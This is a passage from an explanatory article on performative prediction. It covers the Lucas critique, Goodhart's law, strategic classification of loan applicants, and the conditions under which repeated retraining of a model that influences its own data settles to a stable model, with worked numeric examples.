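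Perdomo mainly doubts the value of forecasts that pass. Suppose an event's probability after a forecast p is p + 0.01 if p is at most 0.5, and p − 0.01 if p is higher. A forecaster who alternates between 0.5 and a value just above it passes every continuous check. The event then happens about half the time, and the average squared error is about 0.25, practically the worst possible here. Announcing 0 would make the event's probability 0.01, and announcing 1 would make it 0.99. In either case, the average squared error would be only 0.01.

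This would not be apparent from the calibrated forecaster's data, in which the event happens half the time and 0.5 is the best constant forecast. Perdomo proves a general version of this result for yes-or-no outcomes and squared error. A forecaster that passes a suitable set of checks does at least about as well as every rival in a chosen class, when all are scored on the data that its own forecasts produced. The comparison leaves out the different data that a rival's forecasts would have produced.

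Perdomo concludes that a good predictor must both match outcomes and use its influence on them. But squared error is a poor guide to how it should use that influence. If the event is a student dropping out, a forecast of 1 that makes dropping out nearly certain scores exactly as well as a forecast of 0 that nearly prevents it.

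## Why do patterns learned from the past break when someone acts on them?

A government can change people's plans by adopting a new policy, even if it publishes no forecast. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), the American economist Robert Lucas argued that this effect made the leading economic models of the day useless for comparing policies, however well they forecast. The models used past data to estimate how consumption, investment, prices and wages respond to one another and to policy. Advisers then simulated new policies while holding those estimates fixed. Lucas's objection to holding them fixed became known as the Lucas critique.

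### A trade-off that disappears

Suppose unemployment in some country, in per cent, depends on inflation and on the inflation that people expected:

unemployment = 5 − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation).

When prices rise faster than expected, firms mistake part of the rise for stronger demand for their own products, so they hire more workers. Inflation has averaged 2 per cent for many years, and people expect it to stay there. In some years chance events pushed it up to 3, and unemployment was 4.5. In others it fell to 1, and unemployment was 5.5. A planner who has no data on expectations draws a line through these records and finds

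unemployment = 6 − 0.5 × inflation.

The line fits perfectly. It implies that inflation of 6 would bring unemployment down to 3, so the planner sets inflation at 6. Suppose people's expectations then close half of the remaining gap each year. The last column of the table shows the forecasts of a planner who corrects the line every year by the last error.

| Year | Expected inflation | Unemployment | Planner's forecast |
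|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 5 | 4.5 | 4 |
| 4 | 5.5 | 4.75 | 4.5 |

The policy works for a year. Eventually people expect inflation of 6, and unemployment returns to 5 with inflation three times as high as before. The line through the new data is unemployment = 8 − 0.5 × inflation. Its slope is the same, but the intercept has risen from 6 to 8 because it depends on expected inflation. To keep unemployment at 3, the planner would need inflation of 10 once people expect 6, then 14 once they expect 10, and so on.

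Economists call the planner's line a Phillips curve, after A. W. Phillips, who published a study of British wages and unemployment in 1958. Milton Friedman and Edmund Phelps later argued that permanently higher inflation would not change average unemployment. Modellers tested this by simulation, and Lucas notes that the major models all contradicted it. But the simulations were not a valid test, because they held fixed the behaviour that Friedman and Phelps expected to change.

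By the fourth year the planner's forecast is off by only a quarter of a point. Yet the corrected line still implies that another four points of inflation would permanently cut unemployment by two points. Lucas saw a similar pattern in real forecasting. Forecasters often refitted their equations, rarely used data from before 1947, and adjusted intercepts when recent forecasts had all missed in the same direction. Lucas did not criticise these habits, which improved short-term forecasts, but they suggest that the parameters were drifting. If so, a good forecasting record is no evidence that a model can predict the effects of a new policy.

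### How behaviour depends on policy

Lucas wrote the general problem as two equations. Let y be the state of the economy, x the policy instrument (such as a tax rate), and e and η random shocks:

- policy: x_t = G(y_t, λ, η_t)
- the economy: y_{t+1} = F(y_t, x_t, θ(λ), e_t)

Here λ describes the policy rule and θ describes how people behave. Economists normally estimated θ under one policy rule and assumed it would stay the same under another. Lucas argued that the equations of an economic model describe people's best decisions given what they expect. Those decisions change when the things people must forecast behave differently. Changing the policy rule therefore changes θ as well as x.

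In the planner's country, λ is the average inflation that the policy produces. Once people expect λ, the intercept is θ(λ) = 5 + 0.5λ. A planner who knew this would calculate long-run unemployment as 5 + 0.5λ − 0.5λ, which is 5 under any policy.

The slope of a relationship can change too. In Lucas's model of the Phillips curve, each supplier sees the price in its own market but not the general price level. Let τ² be the variance of prices in single markets relative to the general level, and σ² the variance of the general level around what people expected. A supplier then attributes a share τ²/(τ² + σ²) of any surprise price rise to its own market, and increases supply accordingly. If both variances are 1, the share is a half. If an erratic policy raises σ² to 3, the share falls to a quarter, so the same surprise raises output only half as much. A government that tries to exploit the curve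 with frequent surprises therefore reduces the effect of each surprise on output.

Errors of this kind can be large. Lucas considered a tax credit that refunds part of the price of new equipment. Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had estimated the effects of such credits by treating every tax change as permanent. But governments that use a credit to fight recessions want firms to see it as temporary, so that they bring purchases forward. Let p be the probability that a credit now in force continues next year, and q the probability that a credit now absent arrives next year. If r is the cost of capital and δ the yearly rate of depreciation, switching the credit on raises firms' desired stock of equipment in proportion to

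1 + r + (q − p)(1 − δ).

With Lucas's values of r = 0.14 and δ = 0.15, the expression is 0.29 if firms think a credit will almost never come but will be permanent when it does (q = 0, p = 1). If they think it will come often and never last (q = 1, p = 0), the expression is 1.99, nearly seven times as large. For a credit that is off for five years on average and then on for one, it is about 4.5 times 0.29.

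### Autonomy and Goodhart's law

Economists had known about the general problem for decades. In the 1930s the Norwegian economist Ragnar Frisch used the word autonomy for how well a relation holds when other parts of the economy change. Trygve Haavelmo, also Norwegian, illustrated the idea in 1944 with a car. Tests on a flat, dry road could show exactly how the car's top speed depends on the accelerator pedal's position. A driver could rely on that relation, but it would fail as soon as some part of the engine changed. The physical laws that explain the engine would still hold, so they have more autonomy. The planner's line, like the pedal relation, has little autonomy.

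Lucas credited Friedman, John Muth and Frank Knight with most of his 1976 argument, and Jacob Marschak and Jan Tinbergen with anticipating the criticisms. His own contribution was to identify changing expectations as a systematic cause of failure and to work out the consequences for models that governments were using.

People often confuse the critique with Goodhart's law. In 1975 Charles Goodhart, then an adviser at the Bank of England, remarked that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once the authorities use it for control. A popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. If a health service rewards hospitals for short waiting times, some may start counting later, so recorded waits will shrink while patients wait as long as before.

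Goodhart's law is about a statistic that someone is trying to control, and it does not explain why the regularity fails. The Lucas critique explains failures that occur because people revise their decisions when policy changes what they can expect. It applies even if nobody is targeting the statistic. For example, firms respond differently to temporary and permanent tax credits, whether or not the government has a target for investment. The planner's failure is an example of both, since the planner tried to use a regularity to control an outcome, and the regularity failed because expectations changed.

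### Rational expectations as a repair

To predict the effects of a new policy, an economist needs to know how θ changes with λ, and past data from a single policy cannot show this. Lucas used the assumption of rational expectations, developed by Muth in 1961, that people base their decisions on the true probabilities given the policy in force. This is a fixed-point condition like the one for a correct public forecast, but applied to private expectations. If the planner announces inflation of 6 and people believe it, they expect 6 immediately, and unemployment stays at 5 without even a temporary fall.

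Lucas argued that when a government acts without an announced pattern, people learn about the change gradually, and outside observers cannot predict how their behaviour will shift in the meantime. (Whether such learning ends in rational expectations is a separate question, similar to whether a model ever settles under repeated retraining.) He concluded that economists can forecast the effects of stable rules that people understand, but not those of arbitrary, unannounced decisions. Policymakers who want to predict how citizens will respond must therefore tell them which rules they will follow.

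*Rational Expectations and Policy Evaluation in Macroeconometric Models* added the assumption of rational expectations to versions of two existing models, the St. Louis Federal Reserve model and the FRB-MIT-Penn model, to simulate different rates of money growth. Other economists built new models from what they called deep parameters, which describe people's tastes and the available technology and which policy was not supposed to change. This approach became known as structural modelling. Rudebusch (2002), in *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models*, traces it through models of optimal choice by households and firms to the "New Keynesian" models of recent decades. Economists also began to compare policy rules, such as a formula for setting interest rates, instead of single paths of the policy instrument.

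### How much does the critique matter in practice?

Lucas's argument shows that parameters can change with policy, but not by how much. In *The Lucas Critique in Practice*, Ericsson and Irons (1995) reviewed the evidence in every article in the Social Science Citation Index that cited Lucas's paper, and found virtually no empirical evidence for the critique. They also tested whether an equation for the demand for money in the United Kingdom stayed the same when the processes behind its inputs changed, and concluded that the critique did not apply to it.

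American monetary policy offers a natural test, because the Federal Reserve began to fight inflation much harder after Paul Volcker became its chairman in 1979. According to one set of estimates that Rudebusch cites, the Fed raised interest rates by 0.81 points for each extra point of inflation in the 1960s and 1970s, and by 1.53 points between 1987 and 1997. If the critique matters, models that contain only past values of inflation and output should have broken down around 1980, while structural models should have kept working.

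Estrella and Fuhrer found roughly the opposite in *Are “Deep” Parameters Stable?* (1999), an early version of a 2003 article. They fitted three small models to quarterly data from 1966 to 1997, one backward-looking and two with rational expectations, and tested whether each model's parameters changed in late 1979. For each, they calculated a p-value, the probability of seeing at least as large a change if the true parameters had stayed constant. The backward-looking model had a p-value of 0.35, which is no sign of instability. The simpler rational-expectations model had a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁴, and the other, which allowed for persistent shocks, had a p-value of 0.0015.

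The comparison favours the old models less than it seems to. When Estrella and Fuhrer searched for the most likely break date instead of assuming one, they rejected stability for the backward-looking model too (p = 0.019). The simpler rational-expectations model also fitted badly before the break, when its predictions of inflation had a correlation of −0.75 with actual inflation. That model's failure is evidence against its particular account of people's behaviour, but does not show that behaviour is independent of policy. If a theory of optimal choice gets people's goals, constraints or expectations wrong, its supposedly deep parameters will shift as well.

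In a 2005 journal article, Rudebusch asked whether the old models could look stable even if the critique were true, and simulated economies in which people had rational expectations. Each simulation ran for 120 quarters under an estimated early policy rule and 120 under a later one. Rudebusch then fitted a backward-looking model to the simulated data and applied the Chow test, which checks whether fitting the two halves separately reduces the errors by more than chance would. For each combination of economy and policy change, the test detected a change in at most 15.8 per cent of 5,000 samples. It would give a false alarm in about 5 per cent even if nothing had changed. The parameters had changed in every economy where people looked ahead, but usually by too little for the test to detect.

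That result depends on how strongly people react to policy. When Rudebusch roughly doubled the effect of interest rates on output, the detection rate reached 45 per cent in one case. The result also concerns policy changes of the size the United States had experienced, and Rudebusch warns that a model may be unsuitable for policies outside that range. The planner has this problem, because the data cover inflation between 1 and 3 and the planner wants to know about 6.

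Lubik and Surico (2006), in *The Lucas Critique and the Stability of Empirical Models*, replied that the usual tests were at fault. The Chow test assumes that random errors are equally large before and after the break, but a change of policy can alter the size of the errors as well as the parameters. In their simulations, the central bank's response to inflation rose from 0.4 to 1.5, and the typical error in the inflation equation fell from 1.55 to 0.65. The Chow test detected the change in that equation in 9 per cent of samples, and a corrected test detected it in 45 per cent. For the output equation, the rates were 3 and 17 per cent.

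They then applied a corrected test to American data from 1960 to 2005. It rejected stability for output, inflation and interest rates, whereas the ordinary test missed the changes in output and inflation. A further test dated the breaks to 1983 for output, 1981 for inflation and 1980 for interest rates. This is the best evidence in the dispute that the old equations broke when policy changed. It doesn't establish that new expectations caused the break, because other things changed in the early 1980s too. In simulations, the corrected test has less of an advantage when the policy change is milder. When the policy response to inflation rose from 1.5 to 2.5, the corrected test detected the change in the inflation equation only 23 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for the ordinary test.

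In *What Can Time-Series Regressions Tell Us About Policy Counterfactuals?*, McKay and Wolf (2023) offer a way to predict the effects of a new rule without a complete theory of behaviour. Central banks sometimes depart from their usual rule, either by surprise today or by announcing a later change, and economists can estimate how the economy responds to each kind of departure. Suppose a new rule would lead people to expect a certain path of interest rates. The right combination of departures, all announced today, would lead them to expect the same path under the old rule. If people care only about the expected path and not the reason for it, they will respond the same way in both cases, so economists can use the estimated effects to predict what the new rule would do.

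The proof also assumes that the economy responds linearly, so that doubling a departure doubles its effect. McKay and Wolf say that their method is therefore less suited to policies that change the economy's long-run position, such as a new inflation target. The method would not have helped the planner. In principle it also needs a separate kind of departure for every future period. With only two kinds, McKay and Wolf could closely approximate several alternative rules, but not a rule that holds interest rates constant. Fujiwara and Pagan (2024), in *Re-Examining What We Can Learn About Counterfactual Results from Time Series Regression*, object that the necessary responses cannot be estimated from the data, because announcements about the future add more shocks than the observed series can identify.

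### A deployed model is a policy

A bank that lends by credit score is following a policy in Lucas's sense. The score and its cutoff determine who gets a loan, and applicants who know this can change how they apply. The parameters of the bank's model correspond to λ, and the applicants' behaviour, which depends on those parameters, corresponds to θ(λ).

The distribution map D is more general than Lucas's θ(λ) because it links each deployed model to the data that follow, whatever people's reasons for reacting. But to work out D for a model not yet deployed, a developer needs experiments or a theory of behaviour. Researchers who study strategic classification, in which people adjust their features to get a better decision, have usually borrowed the economists' theory and assumed that everyone knows the decision rule and changes their features whenever doing so leaves them better off.

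Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021), in *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification*, argue that this assumption leads to fragile and sometimes harmful conclusions. Suppose that applicants with a true score of 60 or more repay their loans, and that applicants will raise their displayed score by up to 10 points if they need to in order to get a loan, without becoming any more likely to repay. If the bank sets its cutoff at 60, everyone with a true score between 50 and 60 will display exactly 60. The bank can restore perfect accuracy by raising the cutoff to 70, because all applicants with a true score of 60 or more, and no others, can reach it.

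Three problems follow:

- The displayed scores have a gap below the cutoff and a spike exactly on it. Jagadeesan and colleagues note that real data often lack such abrupt jumps.
- The cutoff of 70 is stable only if every applicant is strategic. If a few never adjust their scores, the bank will see good borrowers between 60 and 70 and lower its cutoff to 60. Applicants from just below 60 then crowd onto the new cutoff, so the bank has to raise it again. No cutoff is the best fit to the data it produces.
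- The rule that is best for the bank makes good borrowers with true scores between 60 and 70 pay to prove themselves. Jagadeesan and colleagues show that, within a broad class of assumptions about behaviour, perfect rationality leads to the optimal rule with the greatest burden of this kind.

Another proposal is that people respond to a slightly mistaken idea of the rule. Some applicants then aim too high and others fall short, which smooths out the gap and the spike. Stable rules exist under more realistic conditions, and the bank's best rule places a smaller burden on good borrowers. A bank that assumes perfect rationality may therefore set its cutoff higher than it needs to, which adds to the burden on good borrowers.

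## Does retraining catch up with the changes a model causes?

When a deployed model starts making more errors, its developers usually retrain it on recent data. Perdomo and colleagues note that many regard this as a tiresome but necessary response to a changing world. If the model itself causes the change, each new version will cause more, and the retraining may never end. The 1954 results showed that a public forecast can often come true even though people react to it. Perdomo and colleagues asked whether the same is true of whole predictive models, and whether plain retraining, with no knowledge of how people react, would find a model that still fits the data after people have reacted to it.

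### Retraining as a search for a fixed point

A model's performative risk is its average error on the data that its own deployment produces. In terms of the distribution map D,

PR(θ) = E[loss(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ),

where Z is a record of features and an outcome. The parameters θ appear twice because they determine both the predictions and the data that test them. Retraining allows for only one of these roles. The developers deploy θ_t, collect data from D(θ_t), and then deploy

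θ_{t+1} = the θ with the lowest E[loss(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ_t).

A stable model is one that retraining leaves unchanged. It need not be the optimal model, which is the one with the lowest performative risk. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that developers can check for stability by collecting data under the current model, refitting, and seeing whether the new model does any better on those data.

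A stable model resembles the correct forecast that Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon studied in 1954, but Hardt and Mendler-Dünner note some differences. The 1954 work dealt with one central forecast, such as a price or a vote share, whereas a predictive model makes a separate prediction for each person. People may change their features as well as their outcomes. A stable model may also still make many errors, since it only has to be the best of the models the developers can choose from.

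Perdomo and colleagues illustrate retraining with a biased coin. Imagine that half the coins are red and half are blue. The model gives red coins a probability of heads of 0.5 + θ, and blue coins 0.5 − θ. The true probabilities depend on the colour and also on the forecast:

- red: 0.5 + μ + εθ
- blue: 0.5 − μ − εθ

Let μ and ε both be 0.2. The first model has θ = 0, so it gives every coin a 50 per cent chance of heads. Red coins then land heads 70 per cent of the time, and retraining gives θ = 0.2. But a forecast of 70 per cent raises the true share to 74 per cent, so the next round gives θ = 0.24. The next two rounds give 0.248 and 0.2496, and the sequence settles at μ/(1 − ε) = 0.25. Each round removes four fifths of the remaining distance to 0.25. At that limit, the model correctly gives red coins a 75 per cent chance of heads.

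### When does retraining settle?

The coins settle because their response to the forecast is weak. To state this for any model, Perdomo and colleagues need a measure of how far one data distribution is from another. They use the earth mover's distance. If each distribution is a pile of earth, this is the least work that turns one pile into the other, where work is the amount of earth times the distance it travels. A distribution map has sensitivity ε if

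distance between D(θ) and D(θ′) ≤ ε × distance between θ and θ′

for every pair of models. When ε is zero, deployment changes nothing. In the coin example, the sensitivity is the ε in the formulas, because raising θ by 0.1 changes the result of a share 0.1ε of the flips.

Their main theorem has three conditions:

- The loss is strongly convex. Plotted against the parameters, it forms a bowl whose curvature is at least γ everywhere, so its slope rises by at least γ for each unit of distance from the bottom.
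- The loss is smooth. Its slope changes by at most β when the parameters, or the data in a record, change by one unit.
- The sensitivity ε is less than γ/β.

Retraining then converges to a single stable model from any starting point, and each round multiplies the remaining distance to that model by at most εβ/γ. For a forecast of a single number with squared error, γ and β are equal, so the condition is ε < 1.

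Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give a short proof by comparing two deployed models, θ and φ. Let G(θ) be the model that retraining produces from the data collected while θ is deployed.

1. Their data distributions are at most ε‖θ − φ‖ apart, where ‖θ − φ‖ is the distance between the parameters.
2. G(φ) is the best fit to the data of φ, so the average slope of the loss there is zero. On the data of θ, the slope at the same point can be at most β times the distance between the distributions, or βε‖θ − φ‖.
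3. The slope grows by at least γ per unit of distance from the bottom of the bowl. The best fit to the data of θ is therefore at most (εβ/γ)‖θ − φ‖ away from G(φ).

If εβ/γ is below one, retraining brings any two models closer together, so by Banach's fixed point theorem, repeated retraining converges to a single model that further retraining leaves unchanged. Ten rounds cut the distance to that model about a thousandfold if the ratio is 0.5, but may leave more than a third of it if the ratio is 0.9.

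This proof assumes that developers see the whole distribution after each deployment. When developers see only samples, Perdomo and colleagues can show only that retraining probably gets close to the stable model and stays there, provided ε is below half the previous limit. The sample size their proof requires also grows very fast with the number of features. With nine features and one outcome, halving the permitted distance from the stable model multiplies the required number of records by about a thousand. Rodemann and colleagues find a more basic trade-off between changing the world and learning from it. They also find, more surprisingly, that retraining on data the model has already distorted can improve the guarantees for new cases.

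### What goes wrong without the conditions

The simplest reason retraining fails to catch up is a sudden jump in the response to a forecast. In the earlier school example, a forecast of 0.6 leads to help and a graduation rate of 0.8, while a forecast of 0.8 leads to no help and a rate of 0.6. Retraining will therefore alternate between the two forecasts forever.

Perdomo and colleagues give a simple example in which retraining never settles. The model predicts a number θ, and the outcome y is 1 if θ is below 1/2 and 0 otherwise. Under the loss (y − θ)², each retraining sets θ to the outcome the previous model produced, so θ alternates between 1 and 0 and no stable model exists. No finite ε bounds how much the outcomes shift per unit change in θ, because an arbitrarily small change across the cutoff changes every outcome.

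Retraining can fail to converge if the loss has no curvature, even when the data respond smoothly and weakly to the model. For example, suppose the loss is yθ, with θ between −1 and 1, and deployment makes y equal to εθ for some small positive ε. If θ starts at 0.5, then y is slightly positive and the best fit is θ = −1. That makes y slightly negative, so the next best fit is θ = 1. Retraining keeps moving θ between −1 and 1 however small ε is, although θ = 0 would be stable. Strong convexity usually only speeds up training in ordinary machine learning, but here it determines whether retraining converges at all.

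Developers can add the missing curvature by adding a penalty of (γ/2)θ² to the loss, a common technique called regularisation. The best fit is then −(ε/γ)θ_t. With ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.2, each round halves θ and flips its sign, so 0.8 is followed by −0.4, 0.2 and −0.1. However, the developers are no longer minimising the original error.

The smoothness of the loss matters for a similar reason. Perdomo and colleagues construct a loss with a sharp kink that makes retraining jump between 2 and −5 when ε is 0.1. If the loss is instead (y − θ)² and y = 1 + εθ, each retraining sets θ to the value of y that the previous θ produced. With ε = 0.5, retraining converges to 2. With ε = 1, there is no stable model. With ε = 2, there is a stable model at −1, but retraining from 0 gives 1, 3, 7, 15 and keeps moving away from it.

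These are worst cases, so retraining may still work on a particular problem when ε is above the limit, though the theorem doesn't guarantee it. A stable model can exist even when retraining fails to find it. Perdomo and colleagues prove that one exists for any finite ε if the loss is convex and continuous and the parameters stay within a closed, bounded range. Like the 1954 proof, this one establishes existence without showing how to find the solution.

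### People who change their features to get a better score

Strategic classification gives the distribution map a definite form by modeling how applicants adjust their features to suit a known rule. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (Podimata, 2025) describes a basic version in which each applicant weighs the value of a better score against the burden of changing. The changes don't affect the applicant's true outcome in this version, so every adjustment is an attempt to game the rule.

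People who adapt to a model are often really improving, not just gaming it. Podimata notes that a pupil who moves to another school to get a higher class rank may be no better prepared for university, while one who studies more probably is. Some models therefore separate features that affect the outcome from features that are only correlated with it. A bank that makes all adjustment harder would discourage real improvement as well as gaming.

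Perdomo and colleagues tested retraining on the basic version. They trained a logistic regression, a standard formula for estimating probabilities, to predict default from 18,357 records in a public credit dataset, about 45 per cent of them from people who had defaulted. Applicants could alter three of the ten features: the share of their credit they used, their number of open credit lines and their number of real estate loans. An applicant who lowers a feature with weight θ by x gains θx, minus a penalty of x²/(2ε) for making the change. The net gain is greatest at x = εθ. If the weight is 2 and ε is 0.1, the applicant lowers the feature by 0.2. The number ε, which sets how easily applicants can change a feature, is also a bound on the sensitivity of the distribution map.

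Retraining converged in a few rounds when ε was small and failed when it was large. In a version with only two features, the parameters swung back and forth at the larger value of ε. The theorem's limit was stricter than necessary. With the curvature that Perdomo and colleagues added to the loss, γ/β was at most about 0.027, and only one value of ε they tried, 0.01, met the condition. They also tested adjusting the parameters by one small step per deployment instead of refitting them fully. This method also converged for small ε, although none of the values met the even stricter condition they had proved for it.

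The simulation shows that the theorem can apply to a realistic kind of model, but it provides little evidence about real borrowers. It uses real financial records, but generates applicants' reactions with a formula designed to satisfy the sensitivity condition. The formula assumes that every applicant knows the model's weights, adjusts to them perfectly and finds adjusting equally hard. Podimata points out that applicants seldom have full information about the rule, and that groups differ in how easily they can adapt.

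### Replacing old data or pooling it

So far each new model has learned only from data that the previous one produced. Developers often keep older records too, and this can decide whether retraining settles. Consider a forecast p whose announcement leads to the outcome

y = 3 − 1.5p.

The forecast that comes true is 1.2. In the table, one forecaster always announces the previous outcome, and another announces the average of all outcomes so far. Both start at 1.

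| Round | Last outcome | Average of past outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 1.125 |
| 4 | 1.875 | 1.188 |
| 5 | 0.188 | 1.195 |
| 6 | 2.719 | 1.198 |

The first forecaster's overshoot grows by half in every round. The second makes the same overshoot at first, but each new outcome counts for less in the average, so the forecast changes less each time and settles at 1.2. Moving only part of the way towards each new outcome has a similar effect. A forecaster who moves halfway announces 1, 1.25, 1.188 and then 1.203.

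In *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues (2024) studied pooling for predictive models. They showed that the original theorem cannot guarantee faster convergence, because on some problems the distance shrinks by only the factor εβ/γ each round. They also analysed a related framework in which the data respond to predictions instead of parameters. There, retraining on the latest data converges if a certain measure of the response is below 1. For a very similar class of problems, training on an equal mix of the last two datasets raises this limit to 2/√3 (about 1.155).

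The gain in the limit is modest, but the effect was larger in a credit-scoring simulation. Using two datasets instead of one nearly halved the change in error that each deployment caused, especially in the early rounds. Longer histories helped further, with diminishing returns, while time and memory use rose in proportion to the number of datasets. Khorsandi and colleagues prove that, in the worst case of the original framework, no weighting of past datasets can do more than halve the factor εβ/γ.

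Pooling can also hide the fact that no stable model exists. In the example where retraining gave 1, 0, 1, 0, the average of past outcomes approaches 1/2, so the forecast appears to settle even though every outcome is still 0 or 1. Old records also introduce errors when the world changes for reasons unrelated to the model. A traffic app that averages over five years of data will be slow to reflect a new bridge.

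### How economists studied the same problem

Economists had studied a version of the pooling question long before. Models with rational expectations assume that people already know how the economy responds to their beliefs. In 1989 Albert Marcet and Thomas Sargent examined whether people could learn this through ordinary statistics. They analysed economies in which people forecast by least squares, fitting the line that minimises the squared errors across all past data. These forecasts affect what people buy and sell, which affects the next data point. This is retraining with pooled data, except that the learners are firms and households.

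Marcet and Sargent showed that the long-run result depends on a simpler process, in which beliefs move gradually towards the values they bring about. George Evans and Seppo Honkapohja developed this idea into a general test called expectational stability. For a single forecast, the test is easy to derive from the averaging rule. If the response has slope s near the fixed point, then after n outcomes the next average multiplies the remaining distance by

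1 − (1 − s)/n.

For s = −1.5, the factor is −1.5 after the first outcome, −0.25 after the second and about 0.17 after the third. From then on it stays between 0 and 1, and the distance goes to zero. The distance also goes to zero for every other slope below 1, however negative. If the slope is above 1, the factor is always greater than 1 and the distance grows.

Replacing old data therefore requires a slope between −1 and 1, while averaging requires only a slope below 1. Averaging corrects overshooting, as in the wheat example, but not responses that reinforce the forecast too strongly. In the earlier bank-run example, the slope at the middle fixed point was 1.225, so a newspaper that averages all past results will still drift from 0.6 towards one of the other two forecasts.

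### Neural networks

The convergence theorem requires the loss to form a single bowl when plotted against the model's weights, which excludes most of the models that companies now deploy. A neural network has layers of adjustable weights, and its loss has many dips when plotted against them. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel, 2023) avoids this problem by using the fact that squared error does form a bowl when plotted against the network's predictions. The paper therefore assumes that people react to a model's predictions rather than to its weights, which is also more realistic. Under this assumption, two networks with different weights but identical outputs produce the same data.

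Under this assumption, retraining brings the network close to a unique stable predictor if the response is weak enough. How close depends on how well the network can approximate the best possible predictions.

This result requires a stricter condition on the data. Mofakhami and colleagues replaced the earth mover's distance with the chi-squared divergence, which compares the probability of each possible record under the two models. It is infinite if a record can occur under one model but not the other. The bank whose applicants all crowd onto the cutoff does not meet this condition, because raising the cutoff from 60 to 61 leaves nobody with a displayed score between 60 and 61. Mofakhami and colleagues could not keep the earth mover's distance, because they found an example in which retraining then oscillates for any ε.

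An experiment on credit data tested the result with a small network with six hidden units. Rejected applicants swapped some of their features for a randomly chosen person's. The chance of rejection was the model's estimate plus a constant δ, scaled so that the total never exceeded 1. Retraining converged for δ = 0.7 and δ = 0.9, as the theory predicted. But the guarantee for networks requires δ to be above about 0.67, so even the safest applicant must face about a two-in-three chance of rejection. This leaves the model little influence over who gets a loan, which makes the convergence less surprising.

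The theorem also assumes that each round finds the best network for the current data, but real training usually stops at a good one. Kehrenberg and colleagues report a weaker result by Qiang Li and Hoi-To Wai that covers this case. Li and Wai show that small updates can bring a model to a point where the average slope of the loss is nearly zero on the data the model itself produces. Small steps then no longer improve the model, but a very different model might fit those data better.

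### Worlds with memory and models that compete

The distribution map also assumes that people have finished reacting before the next round begins, but borrowers, for instance, may need years to change their finances. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe an extension by Gavin Brown and others in which the new distribution depends on both the deployed model and the previous distribution. A stable outcome is then a pair of a model and a distribution, where the model is the best fit to the distribution and the distribution stays the same while that model is in use. Retraining reaches such a pair under conditions like those of the original theorem, provided the influence of the past is also weak enough to fade.

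In a simple case, half the people respond to the newest model in each round and the rest stay as they were. This slows retraining in the coin example, where each round removes 40 per cent of the remaining distance instead of 80, though the model still ends at 0.25. In the forecasting example with y = 3 − 1.5p, slow reactions help. If each outcome is half the old one and half the new response, a forecaster who always announces the last outcome converges to 1.2, because the population's slow response already averages the old and the new.

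Competition can have the opposite effect. Imagine two companies whose forecasts p and q both influence the same outcome:

y = 3 − 0.75p − 0.75q.

If the second company never changes its forecast, the first can retrain on the latest outcome and converge, because its own effect has a slope of only −0.75. If both start at 1 and retrain at the same time, their forecasts move together and the combined slope is −1.5, so they repeat the diverging column of the table. Each company could correctly measure its own influence as below the limit even though their forecasts never settle.

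Hardt and Mendler-Dünner cite work by Adhyyan Narang and others showing that competing companies can all retrain their models at once and still converge, if the loss and the responses are regular enough. Georgios Piliouras and Fang-Yi Yu studied several companies that learn from one shared population and, according to Kehrenberg and colleagues, found cases where retraining converges and others where it becomes chaotic.

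These extensions all concern finding stable models, as does most work in the field. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) explains that finding an optimal model requires much stricter conditions.

### What large deployed models violate

A large video platform might retrain its ranking model every day. If the model is a neural network, the original theorem does not apply, and its measure of sensitivity to the model's parameters would mean little anyway, since users see rankings and not weights. The version for neural networks requires that small changes in predictions cause only small changes in how people respond. But only some videos fit on the screen, so a tiny change in a score can determine whether anybody sees a video.

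The platform's users also react to things other than the model. Perdomo and colleagues assume that deploying the same model at two different times produces the same distribution of data, which is false if fashions change or a rival app appears. Because the platform's data change even when the developers do nothing, retraining has no fixed target to reach.

Time is a harder problem in lending, where a bank may have to wait years to learn who defaults. Applicants may also still be learning how the last model worked when the bank deploys a new one. In their survey, Kehrenberg and colleagues consider full retraining practical only when developers can easily draw samples from a simulation. They know of no method that finds a good model in a practical amount of time when developers must rely on real deployments and people adapt slowly.

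Even where retraining converges, the people in the data may change along the way. Fybish and Susnjak warn that repeated retraining can lead a model to rely more and more on the majority, until minority groups make up little of its data. They also cite work in which the final model depends on the starting point. The original theorem rules this out, but it may still happen in real systems. Two banks with the same method and the same kind of customers could then settle on different lending rules because they began with different records.

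Developers would need to know ε to tell which case they are in, and nobody has collected the data to estimate it for a large system. Kehrenberg and colleagues found no real-world dataset that records how a population responded to a range of deployed models. Most experiments add an invented reaction to a fixed dataset. A developer can check whether successive updates get smaller, but a bank that retrains every month on three-year loans may see tiny updates only because most of its borrowers have not yet had time to default.

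## Does a model that has settled predict its world or steer it?

Even when a bank's model is stable, its data come from borrowers who responded to that model. The data do not show who would have repaid under a different one, so the bank cannot use them to tell whether another model would make fewer errors once deployed. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, in which people hear nothing that challenges their beliefs.

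Developers can check stability with a single dataset, but to check optimality they need to know how people would respond to every other model. That is one reason why, as Kehrenberg and colleagues describe, much research looks for stable models as a stand-in for optimal ones. Sometimes a stable forecast is also optimal, as the wheat forecast of 200 dollars was, because its error was zero. Predictive models rarely reach zero error, because chance and missing information cause errors even in the best fit. When a stable model still has some error, another model may do better by making the outcomes easier to predict.

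### Overstating makes the coin more predictable

In the earlier coin example, retraining settled at θ = 0.25, with correct forecasts of 75 per cent heads for red coins and 25 per cent for blue ones. If heads counts as 1 and tails as 0, a forecast f for a coin that lands heads with probability q has an average squared error of

q(1 − q) + (q − f)².

The first term is the coin's randomness, which is greatest at even odds. The second is the penalty for a wrong forecast. At the stable model the second term is zero, so the error is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875.

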